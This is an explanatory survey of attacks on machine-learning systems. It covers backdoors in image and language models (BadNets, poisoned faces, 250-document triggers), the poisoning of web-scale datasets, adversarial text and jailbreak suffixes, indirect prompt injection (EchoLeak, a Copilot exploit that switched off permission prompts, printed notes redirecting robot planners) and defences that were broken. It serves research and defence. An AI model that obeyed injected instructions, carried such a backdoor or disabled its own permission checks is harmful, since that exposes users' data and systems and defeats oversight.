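Microsoft launched an experimental chatbot called Tay on 23 March 2016 and apologised for it on 25 March (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay imitated a young American woman and talked to people on Twitter, some of whom set out to make it say offensive things. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it was repeating their racial and political abuse within hours, and eventually it produced its own. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours of launching it.

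Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". In his statement, which Durusau (2016) quotes in *“Not Understanding” was Tay’s Vulnerability?*, Lee said that these people had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, which he didn't identify, and that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" in its preparations.

Whether this was poisoning depends on how Tay learned, which Microsoft did not publish. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes Tay as using people's responses to refine its conversational model. If those responses changed the model's parameters, abusive users were poisoning it. But a chatbot can repeat a user's words without learning anything. It can also take its tone from earlier messages in the same conversation without changing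 its parameters, which would be closer to prompt injection.

The abuse that Tay composed itself is better evidence of poisoning than the abuse it repeated, but a model that learned from public conversations and then stopped learning can also produce abuse if a user steers it there. Logs could settle whether Tay was poisoned by showing whether it became more offensive towards people who had said nothing offensive to it. Without them, poisoning is only a possible explanation, though the company clearly let strangers influence what its product said in public.

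### A backdoor behind a yellow square

Whatever the users changed in Tay, everyone could see the result within a day. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied an attack whose victim sees nothing wrong. Their victim pays someone else to train a network, or downloads one that is already trained, and checks its accuracy on images that the attacker has never seen. The attack on a network that recognises traffic signs has four steps:

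1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a yellow square the size of a Post-it note.
2. She copies some of the training images of stop signs and adds the trigger to each copy.
3. She labels the copies "speed limit" and adds them to the training set, where the original images keep their correct labels.
4. She trains the network in the usual way and delivers it to the customer.

The training loss is lowest when the network recognises ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies those with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The customer's test images contain no yellow squares, so they never trigger this misclassification.

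Gu and colleagues used a network that sorted American signs into three groups: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They tried three triggers.

| Trigger | Accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the trigger that the network read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

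They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, but this result comes from a single photograph.

With the bomb as the trigger, the backdoor reduced accuracy on clean speed limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a customer might notice by checking each group of signs separately. A backdoor in a digit classifier was much harder to notice. A single bright pixel in the corner could make the network read any chosen digit as any other, while the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

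Gu and colleagues found that a network with a backdoor had groups of units in a late layer that responded only to the trigger. This helped them test whether a backdoor can survive retraining. They took a network trained on American traffic signs, with a backdoor that caused random errors, and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as someone adapting a downloaded model might do. The trigger lowered the retrained network's accuracy to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a network without a backdoor shown the same trigger.

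In its summary, BadNets reports a larger drop of 25 points in accuracy on signs carrying the trigger. To get this drop, the attacker had to multiply the inputs to the trigger units by 20 before releasing the network. The change also cut accuracy on clean Swedish signs to 68.3%, compared with 72.7% for the honest network.

Eykholt and colleagues had to compute stop sign stickers that exploited a network's existing weaknesses. An attacker who plants a backdoor can use any sticker, because she creates the weakness herself, but she needs much more access. Gu and colleagues assumed the attacker controls the whole training process, and in their digit experiments the attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set.

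### Five photographs, or a pair of glasses

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considered an attacker with much less access, who doesn't know the model or the rest of the training data and can only add a few labelled pictures, as a dishonest member of a data collection team might. They attacked a face recognition network trained on about 600,000 video frames to name 1,283 people. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was at least 85% confident in the false name.

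In the simplest version, the attacker took one photograph, made five copies with slight random noise, and labelled them with another person's name. In all ten repetitions of the experiment, the network then gave that name to every new noisy copy of the photograph. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

This backdoor worked only for one photograph. For a trigger that anyone could use, Chen and colleagues chose a pair of glasses and edited them onto pictures of many people, all labelled with the target's name. With purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of about 90%. To hide the glasses from anyone inspecting the data, they also blended them faintly into the training pictures:

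poisoned pixel = 0.2 × glasses + 0.8 × face.

The glasses are faint in the training pictures, but the attacker wears them at full strength to get in. Even so, 57 such pictures were enough for the sunglasses to succeed more than 90% of the time. Black-framed reading glasses, which cover less of the face, succeeded 7.25% of the time with the same number of pictures, but all the glasses passed 90% with 577.

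The 57 poisoned pictures were only about one in 10,000 of the roughly 600,000 in the training set, but they made up roughly 11% of the pictures labeled as the target, because the network had an average of only about 470 pictures per person. How easily poisoned pictures escape notice in a large dataset therefore depends partly on how many clean examples have the label the attacker chose.

Chen and colleagues then tested real glasses on five friends, photographing each from five angles. For each test, they trained the network on edited pictures and real photographs of the other four friends, so it had never seen the face of the person being tested. With sunglasses, two of the five people fooled the network in every photograph after it had trained on 40 poisoned pictures, but the other three never did, even after 200. Reading glasses worked less well, though after 80 poisoned pictures everyone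 fooled the network from at least one angle. The glasses were ordinary ones, whereas the printed frames of Sharif and colleagues had to be designed for each wearer.

The researchers also tried some simple defences. Discarding the 5% of training pictures furthest from the average removed none of the poisoned ones. Retraining only the last layer of a network that someone else had trained on clean faces had mixed effects. The attack using purple sunglasses now took 230 poisoned pictures to pass 90% success, but the one that blended random noise into the whole face took only 11. Neither defence was designed to find backdoors, so these results are weak evidence of what a determined defender could do.

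### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

Chen and colleagues assumed the attacker was an insider, but some security companies learn from files that anyone can upload. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* summarises an incident in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue involving VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files and security companies share the results. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. They traced the rise to many samples that somebody had submitted within a short time.

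An early version of the record, in Hack Liberty's copy of MITRE's catalogue, gives more detail. The samples shared 74% to 98% of their code and all had the same compile time. Someone had made them from one original using metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code into variants. Some variants wouldn't run, but several security companies still classified them as part of the ransomware family. According to the record, the variants poisoned the data that machine learning models use to identify the family. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023) also lists the case as poisoning.

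That conclusion goes further than the published facts. A detector can flag a broken variant because it resembles the original, even if the detector learned nothing from the variant. To prove poisoning, investigators would need to show that a company had trained a model on the variants and that the model then made mistakes it had not made before. The record includes no retrained model or error rate and doesn't identify the uploader. Somebody testing whether rewritten ransomware could escape detection might have left the same traces. The incident does show that an outsider could put many misleading files into a source that security companies rely on.

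### Buying a share of the web

Developers of large models take data from billions of web pages, so the challenge for an attacker is getting poisoned data included. Hundreds of papers had assumed that an attacker could do this. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways to do it.

One attack exploits datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. Some of the domain names have since expired, and anyone who buys one can replace the images at its addresses. Later users then get the new image with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who built the dataset and the people who download it see different images.

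In "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" (2023), Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year spent on expired domains would give an attacker control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought expired domains linked from ten of them, recorded the requests, and returned an error message instead of an image. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

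The $60 buys whichever images are cheapest, but an attacker can't change the captions, so she usually needs images whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore allowed a budget of $1,000 for choosing such images in a test on their own computers. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model give a chosen picture a chosen wrong label 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter classify a harmless picture as sexual or otherwise unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

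The second way targets Wikipedia, which many developers use to train language models. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers download periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps whatever a page contained when the copying program reached it. The program took nearly a day to copy the English edition and went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach an article and edit the page shortly before. From the edit history, Carlini and colleagues calculated on cautious assumptions that about 6.5% of such edits would get into the snapshot. They made no edits, and they expected account blocks and limits on editing speed to keep the share of the encyclopedia a real attacker could poison well below 6.5%.

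They also checked whether anyone had already used the first method by searching two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and images. They found only one suspicious case, which belonged to a company showing advertisements. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, since the search covered only two datasets and would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

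A dataset's publisher can guard against altered images by listing a cryptographic hash for each one, a short code that changes if the file does. Users can then discard any image that doesn't match. Publishers of six datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted them. But websites often resize or recompress images for harmless reasons. Of the 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original files, so strict checking would discard most of the usable data. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back long enough for editors to correct it.

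### 250 documents

Poisoning a fixed percentage of a dataset is demanding when the dataset is enormous. Researchers had previously poisoned 0.1% of the text that language models learn from. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens of poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

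Researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was normally trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

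The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as if each token were picked at random from 50 equally likely ones. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the output was noticeably gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

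| Model | Clean training text | Share of the text in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | About 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | About 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

At the old rate of 0.1%, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. One likely reason that 250 were enough is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to undo what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the smaller share of poisoned documents.

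The pattern held for other backdoors. In one experiment, the researchers resumed training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples in its training data. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so that a trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

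A summary with the same title by two of the researchers, Davies and Gal (2025), describes the result as holding regardless of model size. The experiments support this only for models of up to 13 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. In its own account, Anthropic more cautiously limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". More complex behaviour, such as making a model that operates software misuse it in certain situations, may take more examples. The poisoned documents also did not pass through a developer's filters, which might well remove pages of random tokens.

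Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, so they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. When they continued training a model that they had backdoored to switch languages, using clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They call earlier evidence on survival inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish could last through later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but they had not planted those backdoors during the first stage.

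## How did the attacks carry over to language models?

An attacker who poisons a document has to get it into a language model's training data. Most other attacks on language models resemble the adversarial examples of 2014, where the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. Researchers took several years to adapt the 2014 methods to text. By then chatbots had arrived, and attackers wanted to do more than make a model output a wrong label.

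### Swapping letters and adding sentences

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a tiny amount, but a word can't be changed that way. A language model splits text into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can follow the gradient to a slightly better embedding, but it will almost never belong to a real token, so she can't type it. Readers can also see any change to a text, and one word can reverse its meaning. A program that rates film reviews, for example, should change its answer when "good" becomes "bad".

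*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) avoided this problem by leaving the original words alone. Jia and Liang tested models that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia, and added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. When they added a sentence about Jeff Dean's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model's answer changed from "John Elway", which was correct, to "Jeff Dean".

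Across 16 published models, the average score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. This attack tried up to five sentences and kept the most damaging. With one sentence chosen at random, the models averaged about 47%, while people's scores fell from 92.6% to 89.2%. Jia and Liang point out that image classifiers make the opposite mistake: they treat two nearly identical pictures as different, whereas these models treated sentences with different meanings as the same.

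Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient on text. They attacked a classifier that sorts news articles by topic and reads them one character at a time. It represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. Replacing character a with character b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so

estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

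where J is the loss and x_a and x_b are the two entries. If the gradient is 0.2 for the current character and 0.9 for another, the swap should raise the loss by about 0.7. A single gradient computation therefore ranks every possible swap in the article. The ranking is only approximate, because a gradient describes tiny steps and a swap is a large one, so the attack keeps several candidates and recalculates after each change.

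The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles by changing at most 10% of the characters, even when only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence counted. People classified the altered articles almost as accurately as the originals. Swapping whole words worked far less well. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps that were likely to preserve the meaning, they fooled a film review classifier on 41 examples, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

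Wallace, Feng and colleagues used the same kind of ranking in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) to find short strings that work on any input. Three unrelated words placed in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. People who know nothing about the model can copy and use such a string, as they can the design of an adversarial patch.

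In another test, models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "nobody" to the front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5% on pairs where the second sentence does follow, even though the researchers had not used that model to find the word. But a person might also read "nobody" as a denial, so some of these errors may be reasonable answers to the altered sentence. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a model that generates text instead of choosing labels. They found a string that made GPT-2, an early language model, write racist text after harmless input from a user.

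### From wrong labels to forbidden answers

Chatbot developers train their models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which researchers call aligning the model. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for inputs that cause harmful behaviour instead of misclassification. They distinguished two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in text or images that the model reads while working for an honest user. Some papers call both kinds "prompt injection" and the second "indirect prompt injection".

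| | Adversarial image of 2014 | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Whoever supplies the image | The user | Someone whose text or image the model reads |
| Result | A wrong label | An answer the developer forbids | An answer or action the user didn't ask for |
| Must people overlook the change? | Yes, by the researchers' own rule | No | Often, if the user might see it |
| Method | Usually gradients | Persuasion, trial and error, or gradients | Usually plain instructions |

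With the new goal, no one had to check that an attack preserved the text's meaning, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. A model that should refuse a request should refuse it whatever words follow, so the attacker can add anything.

### Adversarial pictures and suffixes

Users found the first jailbreaks by hand, for example by claiming to be researchers who needed samples of harmful text. Carlini and colleagues tried to automate the search. They used existing attacks to choose 30 tokens that would make open models output toxic words. The best attack succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no alignment training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chatbot with alignment training.

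The attacks' failure on Vicuna could have meant that alignment training made the model robust, or that the attacks were weak. To find out, the researchers built test cases on GPT-2 for which a brute-force search had already found a successful input. The best attack solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure on Vicuna was poor evidence that the model was robust.

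Images gave attackers an easier route than text. Models that accept images convert them into embeddings and process these together with the words. Because pixels can change by small amounts, an attacker with the model's parameters can compute a gradient from the output back to the image. Carlini and colleagues started with random static, applied projected gradient descent, and made every open model they tested produce the chosen toxic output every time. Their test was lenient, since they counted any output that contained the chosen words. In one reply that counted as toxic in the text experiments, the model swore at the user and then said it was joking.

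They conjectured that a better text attack would also work on aligned models, and Zou and colleagues published one the following month. It adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a request. A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows a million single-token swaps. The attack uses gradients to shortlist promising swaps, tests a sample of them on the model, and keeps the best. The suffix is meant to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has started to comply usually continues. To find a suffix that works across many requests and models, the researchers optimised it on 25 harmful requests and several open models at once, much as Athalye and colleagues had averaged over many views of an object.

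One suffix made Vicuna comply with 98 of 100 new requests. An older method did equally well on Vicuna, but on Llama 2, a more resistant model, its success rate was 35%, compared with 84% for the new method. Zou and colleagues then used 388 harmful requests to test whether suffixes made on open models also worked on commercial ones. In the last column below, a request counts as successful if any of four suffixes worked.

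| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different figures, such as 53.6% for GPT-4. An attack counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, so the table doesn't show how many answers would have helped a criminal. The companies have since replaced all of these models.

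The rate for GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. This made Vicuna a kind of substitute model for GPT-3.5, and attacks tend to transfer well between a model and its copy. For the same reason, the low rate for Claude 2 doesn't prove that newer models were more robust. Zou and colleagues suggest testing this with substitutes trained on Claude's answers. They also suspect that a separate filter blocked some requests before they reached Claude.

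One of the researchers reworded the readable part of each attack prompt that had failed against GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each. The model then complied with nearly all of the requests.

### Instructions in web pages and emails

A jailbreak needs a user who wants the forbidden answer, but Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an outsider could attack a user who had done nothing wrong. An assistant that searches the web or reads email receives the retrieved text in the same stream of tokens as the user's request. The model has to work out which parts are instructions, and an attacker can write text that looks like them. Greshake and colleagues compare processing such text to running a stranger's program.

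In one of their tests, invisible text on a web page influenced Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page from a browser sidebar. An attacker could also put instructions in an email, shared code, or a passage that she tricks the user into copying. Greshake and colleagues warn that an assistant under her control might leak private data, recommend a fraudulent website or give a false summary. If it can send email, it might also spread the instructions to other people's assistants, like a computer worm. Their demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed.

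Wallace and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that someone could alter a web page to control the answers a home assistant took from it. Their reading comprehension models could only return a phrase from the page, whereas an assistant with access to email can act on what it reads. The attack has also become easier to write. An adversarial image works because a classifier fails to recognise what the picture shows. In a prompt injection, the model usually reads the words correctly but follows instructions from the wrong person, so making it better at reading would not fix the problem.

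Companies now register such flaws as software vulnerabilities. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, an entry in the public CVE register for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Aim Security, which discovered the flaw and called it EchoLeak, showed that an outsider could exploit it by emailing instructions to an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

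CVE-2025-53773, published that August, was a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, an assistant that helps programmers write code. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that instructions planted in a project could make the assistant change its own settings so it no longer asked for permission before running commands. An attacker could then run commands on the programmer's computer.

### Printed notes that redirect robots

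Some robots now plan their movements with a language model that accepts images, so an attacker can put instructions on a piece of paper. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) took overhead photographs of a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, with a printed note below the baskets. They gave each photograph to three models and asked for a plan to carry out a command, such as putting a fruit in the blue basket. They wrote 20 notes of four kinds, and counted an attack as successful if the plan did what the note was meant to achieve.

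| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label for a basket or area | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Notice that claims authority, such as a safety notice | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradiction of the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

A more detailed command didn't make the models safer. On Gemini, notes with a new rule never worked against the simpler commands, but they succeeded 38% of the time when the command stated the full sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note a rule to overwrite.

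They also report that the models' explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, and conclude that the models were "knowingly deferring" to it. The explanations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the required format put the choice of basket before the explanation, which may therefore describe the decision without having influenced it.

Their account of Qwen is also doubtful. They say Qwen resisted because it attended less to text in the scene, and that it complied whenever it mentioned a note. But by their percentages, Qwen explicitly rejected a note in about 345 trials and followed a note in 90. Qwen seems to have been both less likely to mention the notes and better at refusing them.

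No robot carried out any of the plans. The study ran every combination of note, command and layout ten times on each model, at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical, so the 1,800 attack trials per model amount to about 180 separate cases. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so the results may not apply to the leading models of August 2026, when the study appeared.

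Other researchers have extended the idea to different machines. Samarakoon and colleagues cite CHAI, a 2025 study by Burbano and colleagues that used optimisation to design signs for attacking models that control drones and cars. *When Prompts Control Robots*, which appears in Waseda University's list of new papers for August 2026, also studies prompt injection, in systems with several agents.

A person can read the notes in the Singapore experiment as easily as the model can, unlike the computed stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on stop signs. The attacker needs a printer and has to know where the camera points, but doesn't need a substitute model or gradients. Covering all text in the photographs before the models processed them stopped every attack, but a robot that sorts medicines couldn't use this defense because it has to read the labels.

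## How fast did the attack literature grow, and why did defences not end it?

Researchers proposed defences against many of the attacks described above, but most of the ones that specialists later examined failed against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. The number of papers on both attacks and defences kept growing.

### Counting the papers

Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* reports that more than 150 papers on the subject appeared on arXiv in two years, around 2017. ArXiv is a website where researchers post work before or instead of publishing it formally. The figure appears in a footnote to a sentence about countermeasures, so it may cover only defences.

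Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote many of the attacks in earlier sections, kept the longest count. His reading guide (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019, links to his list of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, he stopped adding to the list in September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries. A group at Waseda, in Tokyo, has continued it.

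| Period | Papers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to about 2017 | More than 150 | Biggio and Roli |
| Up to November 2019 | More than 1,000 | Carlini |
| Up to September 2025 | 13,697 | Carlini |
| 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026 | 2,806 more | Waseda |

Biggio and Roli's figure is equivalent to about six papers a month. Carlini's list grew by an average of at most 181 papers a month between late 2019 and September 2025, and Waseda's continuation has grown by about 244 a month.

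These rates aren't strictly comparable, because a program chooses the papers in the continuation. Waseda University trained a classifier on the words in Carlini's entries. In tests, it ranked a paper from his list above one from outside it 99.8% of the time. But the continuation keeps any paper that scores at least 40%, including some that the classifier scores as less likely than not to belong. The entries for August 2026 include a paper on firewalls that block database attacks and another on recognising machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. Judging by their titles, neither is mainly about adversarial examples.

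The lists also mix attacks with defences. Of the ten papers the classifier scored highest in August, four have titles that describe a defence or a more robust model, and only two have titles that clearly describe an attack. The other four measure robustness or combine attack and defence.

arXiv itself has also grown, taking in roughly twice as many papers in 2024 as in 2017, and machine learning grew faster than most subjects. One study gives a sense of the field's share. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, searched 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years with a naive Bayes classifier, the method of the early spam filters. It picked out just over 10,000 as possibly related to adversarial examples, or about one in 60. A single figure for the whole decade can't show whether that share was rising. Still, an increase from six papers a month to 244 is too large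 for arXiv's growth or the change of method to explain away.

### Are there too many attack papers?

Zhang, who thinks the field should reward defence research more, tried to separate the two kinds. He took 16 "systematisation of knowledge" surveys, which review mature topics, and labelled each paper they cite by its main contribution. The "all papers" row below also includes preprints and papers from other venues.

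| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security conferences and journals | 189 | 90 | 2.10 to 1 |
| AI conferences and journals | 332 | 297 | 1.12 to 1 |
| All papers | 644 | 518 | 1.24 to 1 |

The surveys cite roughly equal numbers of attacks and defences from AI venues overall, but the ratio varies by conference. They cite more defences than attacks from the general machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and 4.64 attacks for every defence from CVPR, the main computer vision conference. Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them, which averaged 2.15 to 1.

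The overall ratio of attacks to defences depends heavily on which surveys it includes. Zhang's 16 surveys cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, or 1.40 to 1, if a paper counts once for every survey that cites it. The review of black-box attacks by Suya and colleagues accounts for 172 of those attacks and only five of the defences. Without it, the ratio falls to 1.10 to 1. Leaving out a survey of certified robustness as well, which cites 162 defences and 19 attacks, raises the ratio to 1.51 to 1. There are probably more attack papers than defence papers, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

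The numbers of attack and defence papers were roughly equal until about 2015, after which attack papers outnumbered defence papers, with the widest gap in 2021. Zhang links the divergence to the field's expansion, as benchmarks, workshops and standard threat models made it easier to enter. The timing also fits the history above, in which researchers from 2016 applied the methods of 2014 to online services, printed objects, glasses and voice assistants. Each new target was enough for a new attack paper. Both counts fall after 2022, but a survey takes time to write and publish, so it misses recent work. The Waseda figures show no sign of a real decline.

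Zhang considers two objections to calling the imbalance a fault. The first is that a field has to find out how systems fail before it can protect them. He accepts that this may hold for newer topics, but replies that the gap widened as the field matured, when the need for exploration should have been shrinking. The second is that working defences are scarcer than papers about them. Many defences slow a system down, reduce its accuracy or require new hardware, and companies may use others without publishing them. Zhang grants much of this, but points out that outsiders can't test or build on a defence that a company keeps secret.

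The ratio of attack papers to defence papers is a poor guide to which side is ahead, because one attack paper can break the defences proposed in a dozen others. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers don't usually regard breaking one defence as a publishable result, so attack papers tend to break many at a time.

### Defences that failed

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, was one of the first defences to report almost complete success. On one network, it cut the success rate of an attack from 95% to less than 0.5%. It works on the step in which a network turns its raw scores z into probabilities,

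pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. The designer trains a network at a high temperature, trains a second one on the probabilities that the first produces, and sets T back to 1 before use.

In a network with two labels and a temperature of 1, a gap of 5 between the raw scores gives the wrong label a probability of 0.7%. To be equally confident at a temperature of 100, the network has to learn a gap of 500. When the designer returns the temperature to 1, the wrong label's probability becomes e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using ordinary precision rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. But the decision boundary is no further from the image than it was. Carlini and Wagner's attack used the raw scores, whose gradient is still usable, and it succeeded on distilled networks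 every time.

Other designers tried to detect and reject altered images instead of labelling them correctly. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten such detectors, which had mostly done well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and got past all ten. A detector is usually another classifier, so the attacker can add its score to the loss and look for a change that fools both classifiers at once.

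### Why a hidden gradient misleads an evaluator

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences that the ICLR conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, a broader form of the gradient masking that Papernot and colleagues had found. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network sees it. Both 0.34 and 0.341 become 0.3, so the measured slope is zero. An evaluator who runs projected gradient descent sees no progress and reports that the network is robust. But 0.36 rounds to 0.4, so an attacker with a budget of 0.02, starting from 0.34, can change what the network receives by 0.1, five times as much as without the defence.

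To get around this, the attacker keeps the rounding when she computes the network's answer but ignores it when she computes the gradient. Rounding changes values only slightly, so the gradient still points in approximately the right direction. Some of the nine defences added randomness, for example by resizing the image differently each time. She averages the gradient over many runs to defeat these, as Athalye and colleagues had done to make their 3D-printed turtle. Others passed the image through so many steps of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit, and she can replace those steps with a simpler approximation.

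An evaluator can check for signs of a hidden gradient. A black-box attack should never beat a white-box one, because an attacker who knows the parameters can always ignore them, but it did in the experiment by Papernot and colleagues described earlier. A single large step should not beat many small ones. With an unlimited budget, an attack should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, since it could turn every picture plain grey. If any of these checks fails, the attack is weak, and its failure to break the defence is little evidence that the defence works.

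### Thirteen more

Two years later, Carlini, Tramèr, Brendel and Madry tested whether designers had learned from this. They spent two months on thirteen recent defences and broke them all. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) describes some progress. Earlier papers had often shown only that existing attacks failed, whereas ten of the thirteen had at least tried an adaptive attack, one designed with the defence in mind, though these attempts were too weak. Many of the defences failed because they made gradient descent difficult, the same fault found in 2018, although their designers had argued at length that this did not explain their results.

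The four researchers chose defences that looked interesting to them, so their result of thirteen out of thirteen can't be used as the failure rate for defences in general, which nobody knows. By early 2025, researchers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to the AutoAdvExBench paper. The paper's search of arXiv found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence, including some false positives. Independent researchers have probably never attacked most published defences.

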